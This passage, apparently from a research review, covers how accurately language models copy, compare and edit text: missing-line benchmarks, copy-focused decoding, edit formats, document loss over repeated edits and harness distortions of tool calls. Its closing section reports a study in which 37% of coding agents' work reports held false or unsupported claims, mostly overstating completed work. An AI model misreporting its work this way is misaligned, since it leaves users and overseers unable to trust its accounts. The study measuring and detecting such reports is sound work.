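| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gaps marked | 83.3 | 87.4 | 97.7 | 64.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 32.8 | 58.7 | 29.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, gaps marked | 62.1 | 60.7 | 78.9 | 46.8 |
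| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 30.2 | 45.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, gaps marked | 52.1 | 50.4 | 59.2 | 46.8 |

Fu and colleagues propose that attention has trouble with gaps because it works by matching keys, and a missing line has no key in the copy. The improvement from markers fits this explanation, but markers also make the task easier. Instead of comparing the texts, the model can find the line before the marker in the original and copy what comes next. Two of the three models still scored poorly with markers, so missing keys can't be their only problem.

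The order of the texts may also matter. In the standard prompt, the original comes first, and each position can attend only to earlier ones, so when the model processes a line of the original, it has no information about whether the copy contains that line. If the shortened copy came first, each line of the original could attend back to the matching line in the copy. If that line were missing, the match would fail at a token that is present in the prompt. Swapping the two texts would be a simple way to test this.

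The same researchers also tested insertions by adding lines about Harry Potter to poems and pull requests. Three models found almost all the added lines in the poems, with F1 scores of nearly 99.5%, and scored at least 86.2% on the pull requests. These results probably exaggerate how much easier insertions are to find, since a line about Harry Potter stands out in a poem or in code even without the original for comparison. Adding lines from similar poems would be a fairer test.

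Models also scored lower when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that scattered gaps interrupt a model more often than long ones, but part of the effect may come from how the score is calculated. Suppose a model finds every missing line and also lists ten wrong ones. Its F1 score is 95% if 100 lines were missing and 67% if ten were.

Reasoning before answering helped a little, raising Gemini's average from 63.6% to 71.2% and Claude's from 66.9% to 69.6%, but it used about 8,000 extra tokens per answer. The reasoning was often several times as long as the document, so the models may have rewritten the text to find what was missing.

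Claude 4 Sonnet, a somewhat newer model, did much better on two of the three domains. Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues (2026) reproduced the benchmark with it in *Croissant Tasks*, while testing a format for describing experiments. With the original prompts, the model scored 98.6% on poems, 100% on numbers and 44.7% on pull requests.

The researchers got these scores only after changing their procedure. In the first run, Claude often failed to follow its instructions on long prompts, and the pooled score for all domains was 71.3%. It rose to 96.1% after the researchers split the work into batches of 80 rows, checked the number and order of the rows, and reran some batches. Even then, only 63.3% of the answers were exactly right.

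On the pull requests, Claude 4 Sonnet found 99.9% of the missing lines, but its score was low because it listed about 13 lines per example when fewer than four were missing. Newer models have since scored higher, so these results don't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

### Shuffled and changed text

Comparing two texts takes much more work when their parts can be in any order. If two copies each have 100 passages in the same order, 100 checks are enough, because each passage has only one possible match. If the passages are shuffled, checking every possible pair takes 10,000 checks. Ordinary software can avoid most of these by sorting both sets of passages first.

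Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026) include both versions of this task among the 22 in *No More Free Lunch*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model separately on each task, with texts of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. On the 12 tasks where the number of checks grows in proportion to the text's length, the average score fell from 0.910 on the shortest texts to 0.788 on the longest. On the other ten, where it grows faster, the average fell from 0.851 to 0.511. These averages include other tasks, such as finding contradictory claims, so they are only indirect evidence about shuffled copies. On one of the harder tasks, putting shuffled sentences back in order, scores approached zero.

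The researchers also tried a form of attention that takes less compute, in which the tokens of a passage attend only within that passage, while the question and answer attend to everything. This made almost no difference on the 12 easier tasks but lowered the average score on the other 10 by 65.9% at 32,000 tokens. When there are many possible partners, the model seems to need direct attention between passages, as in the first layer of the two-layer construction.

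The best evidence on changed text comes from code. *Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) gave models the old and new versions of 1,000 real files and asked for a diff, a list of the edits that turn the old version into the new one. A program then applied each diff to the old version and checked whether the result matched the new one, ignoring blank lines. When the models were given instructions on the standard diff format, 85% of Claude 4 Sonnet's diffs passed, compared with 76% of GPT-4.1's and 38% of GPT-4o's.

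Many of the failures came from writing the diff rather than finding the change. A further test compared the standard diff format with a simpler one, in which each edit gives the text to find and its replacement. The files and changes were the same for both formats, and the prompts included an example. GPT-4.1 passed 81% of the time with the standard format and 95% with the simpler one. GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 41% to 73%.

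### A verdict, a list or a diff program

A user can ask a model whether two texts are the same, ask it to list the differences, or have it run a program that compares them. Researchers don't seem to have tested all three methods on the same pairs of texts, but related evidence suggests that asking for a list works better than asking for a verdict, and that running a program works better than either.

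Listing the differences divides the comparison into smaller decisions, so one output doesn't have to depend on thousands of matches. A program can also check the list by applying the edits and seeing whether they produce the other text, as Glukhov and colleagues did. But an empty list means the same as answering "same", and a model can leave a difference out of a list as easily as it can overlook one in a verdict.

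*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested models that check AI-written medical notes against transcripts of the consultations. The models compared facts, not exact wording. The study measured how often a model scored a flawed note lower than the same note without the flaw, so 0.5 is chance. Eight versions of the checker got 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

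Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the note for each one worked better than rewording the question or taking votes, which didn't help much. A pipeline that did this in separate steps flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt for the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Both methods still missed most of the notes with omissions.

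A model asked an open-ended question about what is missing can fail even when it is supposed to answer with a list. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), Qwen2.5 models reviewed answer keys and listed entries to add or remove. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries that researchers had added, but restored only 10% and 15% of the correct entries that researchers had deleted. The 72-billion-parameter model restored 37.5%, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for each key that was already complete. The models had no original key to compare with, so these errors also reflect gaps in their knowledge.

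A similar approach for exact text is to divide both documents into corresponding pieces and compare each pair separately. With 100 pieces of 100 tokens, one mismatched token is 1% of its piece instead of 0.01% of the document. But more comparisons also create more chances for a false alarm. If the model wrongly reports a difference in one of every 1,000 identical pairs of pieces, and its errors are independent, it will report at least one difference in about 9.5% of identical document pairs.

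A program doesn't have this trade-off. Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could solve their whole benchmark in time proportional to the length of the text. A program may report differences that don't matter, such as a changed line break, but a model can then help separate these from the important ones.

The program has to receive the original texts, though. If the model retypes them, it may make copying errors that create a difference or hide one. For example, if two contracts differ only in a misspelled name and the model corrects the spelling as it types, the program will receive identical texts and report no difference.

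## Can training or decoding make copying exact?

Fine-tuning a model or changing how software picks its next token can make copies much more accurate, but not reliably exact. If the model only has to select which text to move, a program can move it without changing a character. The model can still select the wrong passage, or start or end it in the wrong place. These methods work with existing models, whereas a new positional encoding usually requires training a model from scratch.

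### Four copying tasks

*When Copying Is Hard*, published in October 2026, tests three small models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B) on four tasks that require copying text from the prompt exactly.

| Task | What the model must return | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Named clauses, with headings, in JSON (a format for labelled data) | 141 |
| Literature | A passage from a scientific paper that begins with given words | 145 |
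| Code | A short explanation of a block of Python, then the block itself | 229 |
| Random keys | A long string that looks like a private key for logging in to a computer | 250 |

The contracts, papers and code are real, and the researchers generated the keys at random. Before scoring, they removed empty lines and any whitespace at the start and end of the output. For code, they also ignored uniform changes in indentation. They marked a copy wrong if it had any other difference.

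The table gives the average exact-match score of the three models in percent. CopyGen is the paper's own decoding method.

| Method | Contracts | Literature | Code | Random keys | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified models | 13.7 | 62.3 | 76.9 | 54.5 | 51.9 |
| CopyGen | 23.6 | 86.4 | 82.7 | 88.4 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 95.0 | 90.6 | 98.3 | 81.3 | 91.3 |
| Fine-tuning and CopyGen | 95.3 | 90.8 | 99.0 | 95.7 | 95.2 |

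The paper describes two main kinds of error. In a drift error, the model writes a wrong token in the middle of the passage and often continues correctly afterwards. One model changed "IPv" to "Ipv" inside a key but copied the characters around it correctly. In an overrun, the model keeps copying past the end of the requested passage. Models can also stop too early, as one did when it copied only the first sentence of a laboratory procedure.

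### What fine-tuning improved

The researchers fine-tuned each model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, in one pass through 658 to 2,250 examples per task. The average score on contracts rose from about 14% to 95%, but most of that gain probably didn't come from better copying. A model gets credit for a contract only if it also finds the requested clauses, includes their headings, puts each clause under the right label and writes valid JSON.

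Two comparisons support this reading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model without fine-tuning, copied 248 of the 250 random keys exactly but got only 56% of the contracts right. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B got 90% of the contracts right, up from 6%, but only 56% of the keys, up from 54%. It had learned what a contract answer should look like without becoming much better at copying random characters.

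Fine-tuning did help the other two models on the key task, raising Qwen3-8B from 67% to 90% and Ministral-8B from 43% to 98%. This task involves very little selecting or formatting, so these gains are better evidence that training can improve copying itself.

Some of the expected answers are questionable. In the paper's contract example, the expected answer includes "201380721_5" in the middle of a sentence. This looks like a document number from a page footer, but a model that left it out would fail. In the literature example, the source contains the citation "[33]" but the expected answer doesn't, so a perfect copy would fail. Fine-tuning on many answers like this would teach a model to drop citations. Two examples don't show how common such problems are, but they are a reason not to treat every failure as a copying error.

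Training can also make a model quote more often, which is different from making its quotations exact. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) used 365 examples to train models to prefer answers built from phrases in the supplied documents. On a test whose documents contradict common knowledge, their version of Llama-3-8B answered 92.8% of questions correctly, compared with 80.2% for the best competing method, which used 18,000 training examples. But they measured copying as the share of an answer's tokens that belong to copied phrases, so one wrong token in a 100-token quotation would lower that share by only about one percentage point.

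### How CopyGen works

CopyGen adds three small networks to the model without changing the model's own weights. The researchers trained these networks on examples of each task. CopyGen makes three decisions at each step of writing.

1. **When to copy.** Software finds the longest stretch at the end of the output that also occurs in the source. If it is at least five tokens long, the first network chooses between copying and ordinary writing, based on the length of the match and the model's internal state.
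2. **How far to copy.** The second network proposes a number of tokens to take from the source, starting just after the match. For Qwen3-8B on scientific passages, the median proposal was 197 tokens.
3. **Which tokens to accept.** The model scores every proposed token against the alternatives, and the third network adds a correction of between −8 and +8. The software accepts tokens up to the first one that fails the test below. The median accepted stretch was 140 tokens.

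A proposed token passes if

(score of the source token − highest score of any other token) + correction > 0.

Suppose the source has "P", and the model scores "P" at 12.0 and "p" at 12.3. The difference is −0.3, so ordinary decoding would write "p". A correction of +1 raises the difference to 0.7, and the software accepts "P". At the end of a clause, the next token in the source might score 0.2 higher than any other token even though the copy should stop there. A correction of −1 lowers the difference to −0.8 and ends the copy.

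If the matching text occurs at several places in the source, the software tries several continuations and uses the one with the longest accepted stretch. If it accepts none, the model writes one token as usual, except that the third network also corrects the scores of tokens that would continue the source.

Almost all of the improvement in accuracy comes from the learned corrections. Without them, each model's average was within half a percentage point of its original score. A fixed bonus for source tokens helps much less. Adding 1 to every difference raised Qwen3-8B's average on contracts, literature and code from 58.0% to 59.5%, compared with 72.9% for the learned corrections. A fixed bonus prevents some drift errors, but it also makes the model more likely to copy past the end of the passage.

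The third network therefore has to learn where passages end, and that depends partly on the kind of document. CopyGen for Qwen3-8B scored 34.8% on contracts when trained on them, but only 16.3%, the same as the unmodified model, when trained only on literature and code. Leaving literature out of the training mattered less, lowering the score on literature from 86.2% to 85.5%.

CopyGen adds little to most of the fine-tuned models. About three quarters of the rise from 91.3% to 95.2% comes from one case, Qwen3-4B on random keys, where the score rose from 56.0% to 90.4%. On contracts and literature, the scores of the two fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter models didn't change.

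The method may also have trouble with repetitive text, which none of the four tasks covers. Its matching step is a form of context-based copying, so in a run of identical letters, when the copying stops would again depend on the model and the small networks.

### Why faster copying isn't always more accurate

Other methods also take tokens directly from the source, but only to save time. A transformer normally writes tokens one at a time, but it can check many proposed tokens in one pass. Speculative decoding uses this to write faster. Usually a smaller model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them. LLMA and CopySpec instead find a place in the source that matches the recent output and propose the tokens that follow it. *Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026) describes a similar method called prompt-lookup decoding.

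These methods keep a proposed token only if the model would have written it anyway. If the source has "IPv" but the model gives "Ipv" a higher score, the software proposes "IPv", discards it, and outputs "Ipv". In *When Copying Is Hard*, LLMA raised the average speed from 59 to 282 tokens per second and CopySpec raised it to 192, but both left the exact-match score at 51.9%. CopyGen can change the output because its corrections can override the model's choice. It was also faster, at 901 tokens per second. The gain was smaller in software already optimized for speed, where Qwen3-8B ran about 5.7 times as fast on average but only about 1.2 times as fast on code.

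A stricter approach is to block every token that doesn't continue the source. The researchers tested a decoder based on PICARD, a method originally designed to keep database queries grammatical. It raised the average score on code from 76.9% to 89.4%, but hardly changed the scores on literature and random keys. It scored zero on contracts because JSON puts quotation marks around each clause and writes a line break as a backslash followed by the letter n. These characters aren't in the source, so the decoder blocks them.

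Even without JSON, a hard constraint doesn't determine where a passage ends, because the sentence after the requested clause is also in the source and copying it breaks no rule. The model can stop too early if the decoder lets it stop at any point, and it has to copy past the end of the clause if the decoder forbids stopping while source text remains. The researchers also tried a simple rule that always copies the longest matching continuation, without consulting the model. It got 93% of the code examples right but only 12% of the literature, and none of the contracts or keys.

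### Naming the text instead of writing it

A model can give a program the name of a file or variable, or a range of lines, and have the program copy the characters, so the model doesn't have to write them out. In the test by Haque and colleagues, for example, a model could have written code that reads the 500 numbers from a file instead of typing 14,000 digits.

The model still has to write the name correctly, but names are short, so a mistake is much less likely than in a long text. A misspelled file name usually causes an error message, unless another file has that name, while a wrong digit in a long list doesn't.

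Liu tested this approach for editing. The model writes a short program whose instructions either copy a range of lines or insert new text, and ordinary software uses it to build the edited document. When Liu used a comparison program to work out the right instructions for 482 edits to documents and code, the software rebuilt every edited text exactly.

These instructions copied 98% of the tokens in the prose documents but only 74% in Python and 79% in JavaScript. The copy instruction works on whole lines, so if one character in a line changes, the model has to write the entire line and could still make a copying error in the part that should stay the same.

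Choosing the lines is the harder part. When Liu randomly moved both ends of every range by up to one line, the share of exact results fell from 100% to 15.5%. A line number that is off by one, the smallest possible error, can delete or duplicate a whole line. When a model writes out the text instead, an error may affect only one character.

Models make this mistake often. Liu fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 385 examples and tested it three times on 33 Python bug fixes. It produced the exact result in 17% of attempts, compared with none before training. It chose the right starting line for about two thirds of the ranges and the right final line for about half. Larger models, given only a prompt explaining the format, did better on 131 document edits. GPT-5-mini got 80% exactly right, Claude Haiku 50% and DeepSeek-V3.2 43%. The models could also insert the wrong new text, so not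 all the failures were wrong ranges.

A model can be worse at specifying line ranges than at copying text. In a test of only four documents, Qwen2.5-7B made all four edits correctly when it rewrote the full text and none when it used line ranges.

### Edits that quote the old text

To change a file, a coding agent can rewrite the whole file, give line numbers, or quote the old text and supply its replacement. The last format, called search and replace, requires exact copying, but only of a short passage, and a program can check the quotation before it changes anything. The instructions to the editing model in *ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, are typical in requiring that the search text match the file exactly, including spaces and indentation, and occur in it only once.

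In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested what happens when an edit no longer fits the file. The study used 640 edits to 224 Python files, and each edit had a known correct result. Althoubi wrote each edit in several formats, then changed the file's indentation or added or removed lines above the edit. The table shows how often the edit still worked and how often it damaged the file without an error message. In the remaining cases, the program rejected the edit.

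| How the edit identifies its place | Correct | Wrong, with no error message |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring differences in whitespace | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quotation, approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

Exact quotation failed most of the time, but never silently. An agent can reread the file and retry a rejected edit, but it may never notice a silent error. Even in unchanged files, 12.7% of edits that named a function instead of quoting it replaced the wrong function, because some files contained several functions with the same name.

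An exact quotation doesn't identify where to make an edit if the quoted text occurs more than once. When Althoubi's program accepted the first match instead of rejecting ambiguous ones, 2% of the exact-quotation edits went to the wrong place. In Liu's comparison of formats, 11 of 97 search-and-replace edits failed for the same reason, even though every quotation was correct.

Some agents accept approximate matches so that imperfect quotations still work. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) tries nine kinds of match in turn, starting with an exact one. Some later kinds compare only the first and last lines strictly and accept a loose resemblance in between. Approximate matching can turn a harmless copying error into a change in the wrong place. In Althoubi's tests, it silently damaged 39% of files when an edit had several parts, because each part then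 had less text to identify it.

Approximate matching may also be less useful than it seems. In *Hashline vs Replace*, the programmer nwyin recorded 134 search-and-replace edits by three models, of which 20 failed. In about 11 of the failures, the model invented the text it was trying to replace, and in about eight it included line numbers that weren't part of the file. Only one failure was a whitespace error. Allowing small differences in whitespace and characters never made a failing edit succeed. The sample is small, but it suggests these models usually either quote a short passage exactly or fail to quote it at all.

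Another option is to give each line a tag that is easy to copy. *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (Bölük, 2026) changed only the harness, the ordinary software that runs a model's tool calls. The harness shows each line with its number and a two- or three-character code computed from its content, such as "2:f1". The model identifies the line by this tag, and the harness rejects the edit if the code no longer matches the line's content. A two-character code like this one has 256 possible values, so a changed line would still match by chance about once in 256 times.

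Bölük tested 16 models on 180 bugs in a large JavaScript project. For most models, tags worked at least as well as search and replace. Nearly all of them did worst with a patch format that OpenAI uses. Half of Grok 4's patches failed, and Grok Code Fast 1 fixed 6.7% of the bugs with patches but 68.3% with a different format. Like the contract scores, these failures probably reflect an unfamiliar format more than an inability to copy.

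The advantage of tags over search and replace is less certain. In nwyin's retest, with 20 tasks in each of three programming languages, Gemini 3 Flash scored 95% on Python with search and replace and 70% with tags. On TypeScript it scored 80% with search and replace and 85% with tags, a difference of one task.

Training a model on a format doesn't remove these differences. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B separately on each format and measured how often its first attempt passed the code's tests. It passed 57.1% of the time when it rewrote everything, 54.4% when it quoted the surrounding lines, and 33.2% when it used line numbers. Numbering the lines in the prompt raised the line-number result only to 37.7%. Patches with line numbers nearly always applied, but they often damaged the code because the program applying them didn't check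 the old text.

The best single format in that comparison replaced whole functions and passed 57.3% of the time. The model has to copy more unchanged code than in a line-by-line edit, but it doesn't have to choose arbitrary lines as boundaries. For code longer than 300 tokens, this format used about 16% fewer output tokens than a full rewrite, with about the same accuracy.

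## How accurate are records and documents that pass through a model?

Documents lose content when a model edits them many times, and models' reports of their own work often contain errors. In a stress test from April 2026, the best of 19 models lost about a fifth of a document's content over 20 edits. In a separate sample of reports by coding agents, more than a third contained a false or unsupported claim. Miscopying is only one possible cause of these problems, and identifying the cause usually requires records the model didn't write.

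### Twenty edits to one document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that measures how much of a document survives a long series of edits. It has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Every edit has an inverse. For example, the model is asked to split a charity's ledger into a separate file for each expense category, then to merge the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger, so the researchers don't need an answer key.

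Each test chains ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. The model makes each edit in a new session and receives only the current documents and the instruction, so it can't look up the original. The documents it edits have about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, and the prompt adds 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents not needed for the edit.

Software scores the final version by splitting it and the original into parts and comparing them. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg doesn't, so the score is less strict than exact match.

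The table shows average scores out of 100 for seven of the models. The last column gives the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
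| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| Grok 4 | 91.7 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 61.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The top three models lost an average of 25%, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. A good early score didn't guarantee a good final one. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20.

Most of the damage came from a few bad round trips rather than many small errors. Large losses account for 86% of Gemini's total, and 62% of its runs had no large losses. A score of 80.9 therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of every document was wrong. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest models mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are probably harder to notice because nothing appears to be missing.

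Scores were lower on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Removing the unneeded documents from the prompt raised its main score from 71.5 to 77.8. When the researchers extended the test to 100 edits, its score fell below 60 and was still falling, though more slowly.

Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models scoring at least 98, the researchers' threshold for readiness for unsupervised work. Gemini reached that threshold in only 11 of the 52 fields. One likely reason for the high Python scores is that developers can train models on code with automatic tests, which penalize small errors.

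### Is this a failure of copying or of editing?

DELEGATE-52 measures copying errors and calculation errors together. If a model converts a ledger to euros and back, a wrong amount could come from bad arithmetic or a miscopied digit. The researchers score only complete round trips, so they also can't tell whether the error occurred in the conversion to euros or the conversion back.

Two of their findings suggest that editing causes much of the damage. Models had more trouble with tasks that reorganize a whole document, such as splitting, merging and classifying, than with local changes. They also did better on repetitive documents, such as chess games and descriptions of molecules, even though repetition makes exact copying fail in the tests described earlier. But these documents differ from the others in many ways and are far less repetitive than a thousand identical letters. Asking the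 models to return each document unchanged would help separate copying errors from editing errors.

Laban and colleagues also tested whether a model could replace their parsing software for scoring. GPT-5.4 rated how closely two versions of a document agreed in meaning, from 0 to 100. Over 9,851 pairs, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the software's scores. On the roughly 4,600 pairs in which the two versions had similar lengths, the correlation was 0.47, which corresponds to about 22% of the variation in rank. Model judges tended to give high ratings to documents that looked like the original but contained serious errors, so a high rating is weak evidence that a document survived an edit. The parsing software makes mistakes too, so not every disagreement is the judge's error.

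### Would better tools prevent the damage?

Four GPT models scored about 6 points lower on average when they had tools for reading files, writing files and running code. GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3.

In the Hacker News discussion *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the programmer Simon Willison objected that the test's file tools could only read or write a whole file, so a model that edited with them had to retype everything. Coding agents usually have a search-and-replace tool. The models could have written code to do the same, but GPT-5.4 used code alone for only 45% of its edits and retyped the whole file for 49%.

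The researchers largely accept this limitation. Their May 2026 follow-up, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and their tools as unrepresentative of commercial systems. The experiment shows that access to tools alone isn't enough, but it doesn't show how well a model would do with good editing tools.

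Later evidence on agents is mixed. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark published in July, finds that agents still lose track of a document's state over several edits and damage formulas, styles or headings while making local changes. In *When Do Agents Help?* (2026), agents matched passages of classical texts with their English translations. In 445 of 452 sessions, they used code to extract the English passages instead of retyping them, which avoids copying errors within a passage.

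Models have also improved quickly. The version of GPT-4o in the table scored 14.7, and the version of GPT-5.4, from 16 months later, scored 71.5. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

### One order number in four records

An agent that uses tools can leave four records of the same fact: the result the tool returned, the text the harness showed the model, the call the model wrote next, and its final report to the user. Suppose a customer asks for a refund, and an agent looks up the order and finds that its number is 58214407.

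| Record | How a wrong number could get in | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's result | The search finds the wrong order | Someone who checks the database |
| Text shown to the model | The harness cuts off the line, hides some digits or leaves out a label | Someone who compares this text with the tool's full result |
| Model's next call | The model swaps two digits or takes the number from another line | A program that compares the call with the text shown, or the refund tool if no such order exists |
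| Model's report | The model writes a different number or describes a refund that never happened | The customer, or a program that compares the report with the calls |

The model itself is poorly placed to notice a fault in the first two records, because it sees only what the harness shows it.

Suppose the model swaps the last two digits of the order number in its refund call and writes 58214470. If no order has that number, the tool returns an error and the model can try again. If another order has it, a stranger gets the refund and the model gets a message that the refund succeeded. The risk depends on how the shop numbers its orders. If a million orders have random eight-digit numbers, a random wrong number has about a 1% chance of belonging to a real order. If the shop numbers orders in sequence, almost any error in the last few digits will produce another real order's number.

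### What the harness leaves out

A tool can work correctly and still mislead the model through the text that describes its result. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive of 17,807 documents. When a user asked for documents from 1920, the search tool fetched 20 of the 4,772 matching documents and returned the message "Found 20 document(s)" to the model. Another tool reported searching the full text of a document when it had searched only the first million characters.

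Jeffries gave three models the same results in two wordings, one that left out such limits and one that stated them. When the wording left out the number of matches, 62% of the answers contained false claims about the total, compared with none when it stated the number. For searches that covered only part of a document, stating the limit reduced false claims from 100% to 8%. The improved wording also included some instructions to the model, so the added facts may not account for all of the improvement.

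Models that checked the answers were misled by the same missing information. In tests of three kinds of missing information, three models each judged the same 30 false answers. All three accepted every answer when they saw the misleading text and rejected every one when they saw the complete text. A checker that reads only what the first model read can confirm that an answer follows from that text, but not that the answer is true.

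An identifier can also be wrong even when every digit is copied correctly. The archive numbers documents and scanned pages separately, and all but two of the document numbers also belong to unrelated scans. If an agent requests a scan by document number, the system returns the wrong scan without an error. Jeffries asked models for a scan number when the tool's output contained only a document number. Even with clear labels, 94% of the answers presented another identifier as the scan number, and only 7 of 120 correctly said that the output didn't contain one.

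Harnesses also shorten long outputs or save them to a file for the model to open. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) compared these methods using a chemistry simulator that always gives the same output for the same input. In one condition, the harness put the simulator's report into the model's context, cutting it to 100,000 characters if it was longer. In another, it saved the report to a file and showed the model an index.

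With the index, three GPT models did not open the report in 42–60% of runs. They usually answered from a second output file they had the simulator create, which gave the same values with more digits. In one run, the pH was 2.751 in the report and 2.75065 in the second file. Both were correct, but GPT-5.1 answered 2.750, cutting off the last two digits instead of rounding.

In runs where the model had seen a value that rounded to the right option but truncated to a wrong one, GPT-5.2 chose the truncated option in 26 of 35, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in one of 35. Reminding the GPT models to round correctly didn't help. When they were told to answer from the report, they answered correctly about 99% of the time if they had seen the right value.

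Some harnesses mask passwords and other secrets in a tool's output before the model reads it. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) explain in *Say Shibboleth* that an agent may then try to log in with the masked version. Anyone who compared the failed login with the original output would think the model had miscopied the password, although it had copied the masked text exactly.

### Wrong identifiers in tool calls

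Researchers don't seem to have measured how often agents miscopy a character of an identifier in everyday tool calls. The rate is probably low for strong models, since identifiers are short and rarely repetitive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, copied 248 of 250 random keys exactly in the test described earlier. Choosing the wrong identifier, as in Jeffries's archive, may be a more common mistake than miscopying the right one.

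A single wrong value can make a task's result wrong if the tool accepts it. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), researchers replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a wrong value of a valid type. This raised the share of tasks with a wrong result from 52.4% to 74.5%. In runs where the agent made at least one call and no call failed validation, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The wrong value turned 286 tasks from right to wrong, and in 157 of them the agent never repeated the call with the right value.

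Agents are more likely to recover when the tool rejects the call. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) found that every model it tested made errors during tool calls, possibly by passing wrong arguments or requesting things that don't exist. These errors did not correlate significantly with a model's overall success rate, perhaps because the error messages helped models correct themselves.

An agent sometimes has to repeat an identifier it made up. If a payment request times out, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through. Services can avoid paying twice if the agent labels the request with a key and sends the same key when it retries. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), agents used keys in 98% of test episodes when every tool accepted them, and the rate of duplicate actions fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining duplicate, the agent had either sent the first request without a key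 or changed the key when it retried.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, had less success with keys. Their pilot had only 17 episodes and used one small model, gpt-oss-20b. Harmful actions followed in six episodes without keys and still in five with them, because the model kept writing new keys for the same operation. A changed key could be a copying error, or the model might have treated the retry as a new operation, and the log would show two different keys in either case.

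### The call can change after the model writes it

Even a correct tool call may not reach the program intact, because it first passes through the harness and often a command shell, which can reinterpret quotation marks and backslashes. For example, a program may receive console.log(test) instead of console.log("test"). Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, studied 47,828 shell commands from developers' sessions on Windows. Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% of the commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text. When it altered backslashes, which Windows uses in file paths, the wrong action ran without an error message in 80.7% of cases.

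An ordinary log doesn't show these changes because it records the command as the model wrote it and the result that came back. Standard methods, using such logs, attributed 95.1% of the failures in these sessions to the model, although the route between the model and the program caused more than half of them. To find the real cause, Yang, Li and colleagues replaced the program at the end of the route with one that only reported what it had received.

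A tool's message can also be wrong. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examined 25 tools that change data in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, and found that at least five didn't behave as described. It recommends judging an action by the data stored afterwards rather than by the tool's success message.

### What agents report about their work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%).

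They also analyzed 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, such as calling a task complete when part of it was missing. Another 13% misdescribed something in the record, and 8% credited a real result to the wrong source, object or version. Only 11 claims, about 3%, involved a wrong quantity, so miscopied numbers can explain few of these errors, though users may notice an unfinished task more easily than a wrong digit.

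In one case, an agent created four to-do files and reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14. The directory listing showed ten. The agent might have miscounted, added the four new files twice or written the wrong number, and the report doesn't show which. In another case, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but on an older version of the software without the fix.

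With the full record of the work, another model can catch many of these errors. Yang, He and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report, the record of the work and a guide to the common kinds of error. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When it had the same records but only a general request to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%.

### When only the model's account survives

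Suppose the only surviving record of the refund is the agent's final report. The table shows four ways the refund could have gone wrong. The right order is 58214407 in all four.

| What happened | Order number in the refund call | Order number in the report |
|---|---|---|
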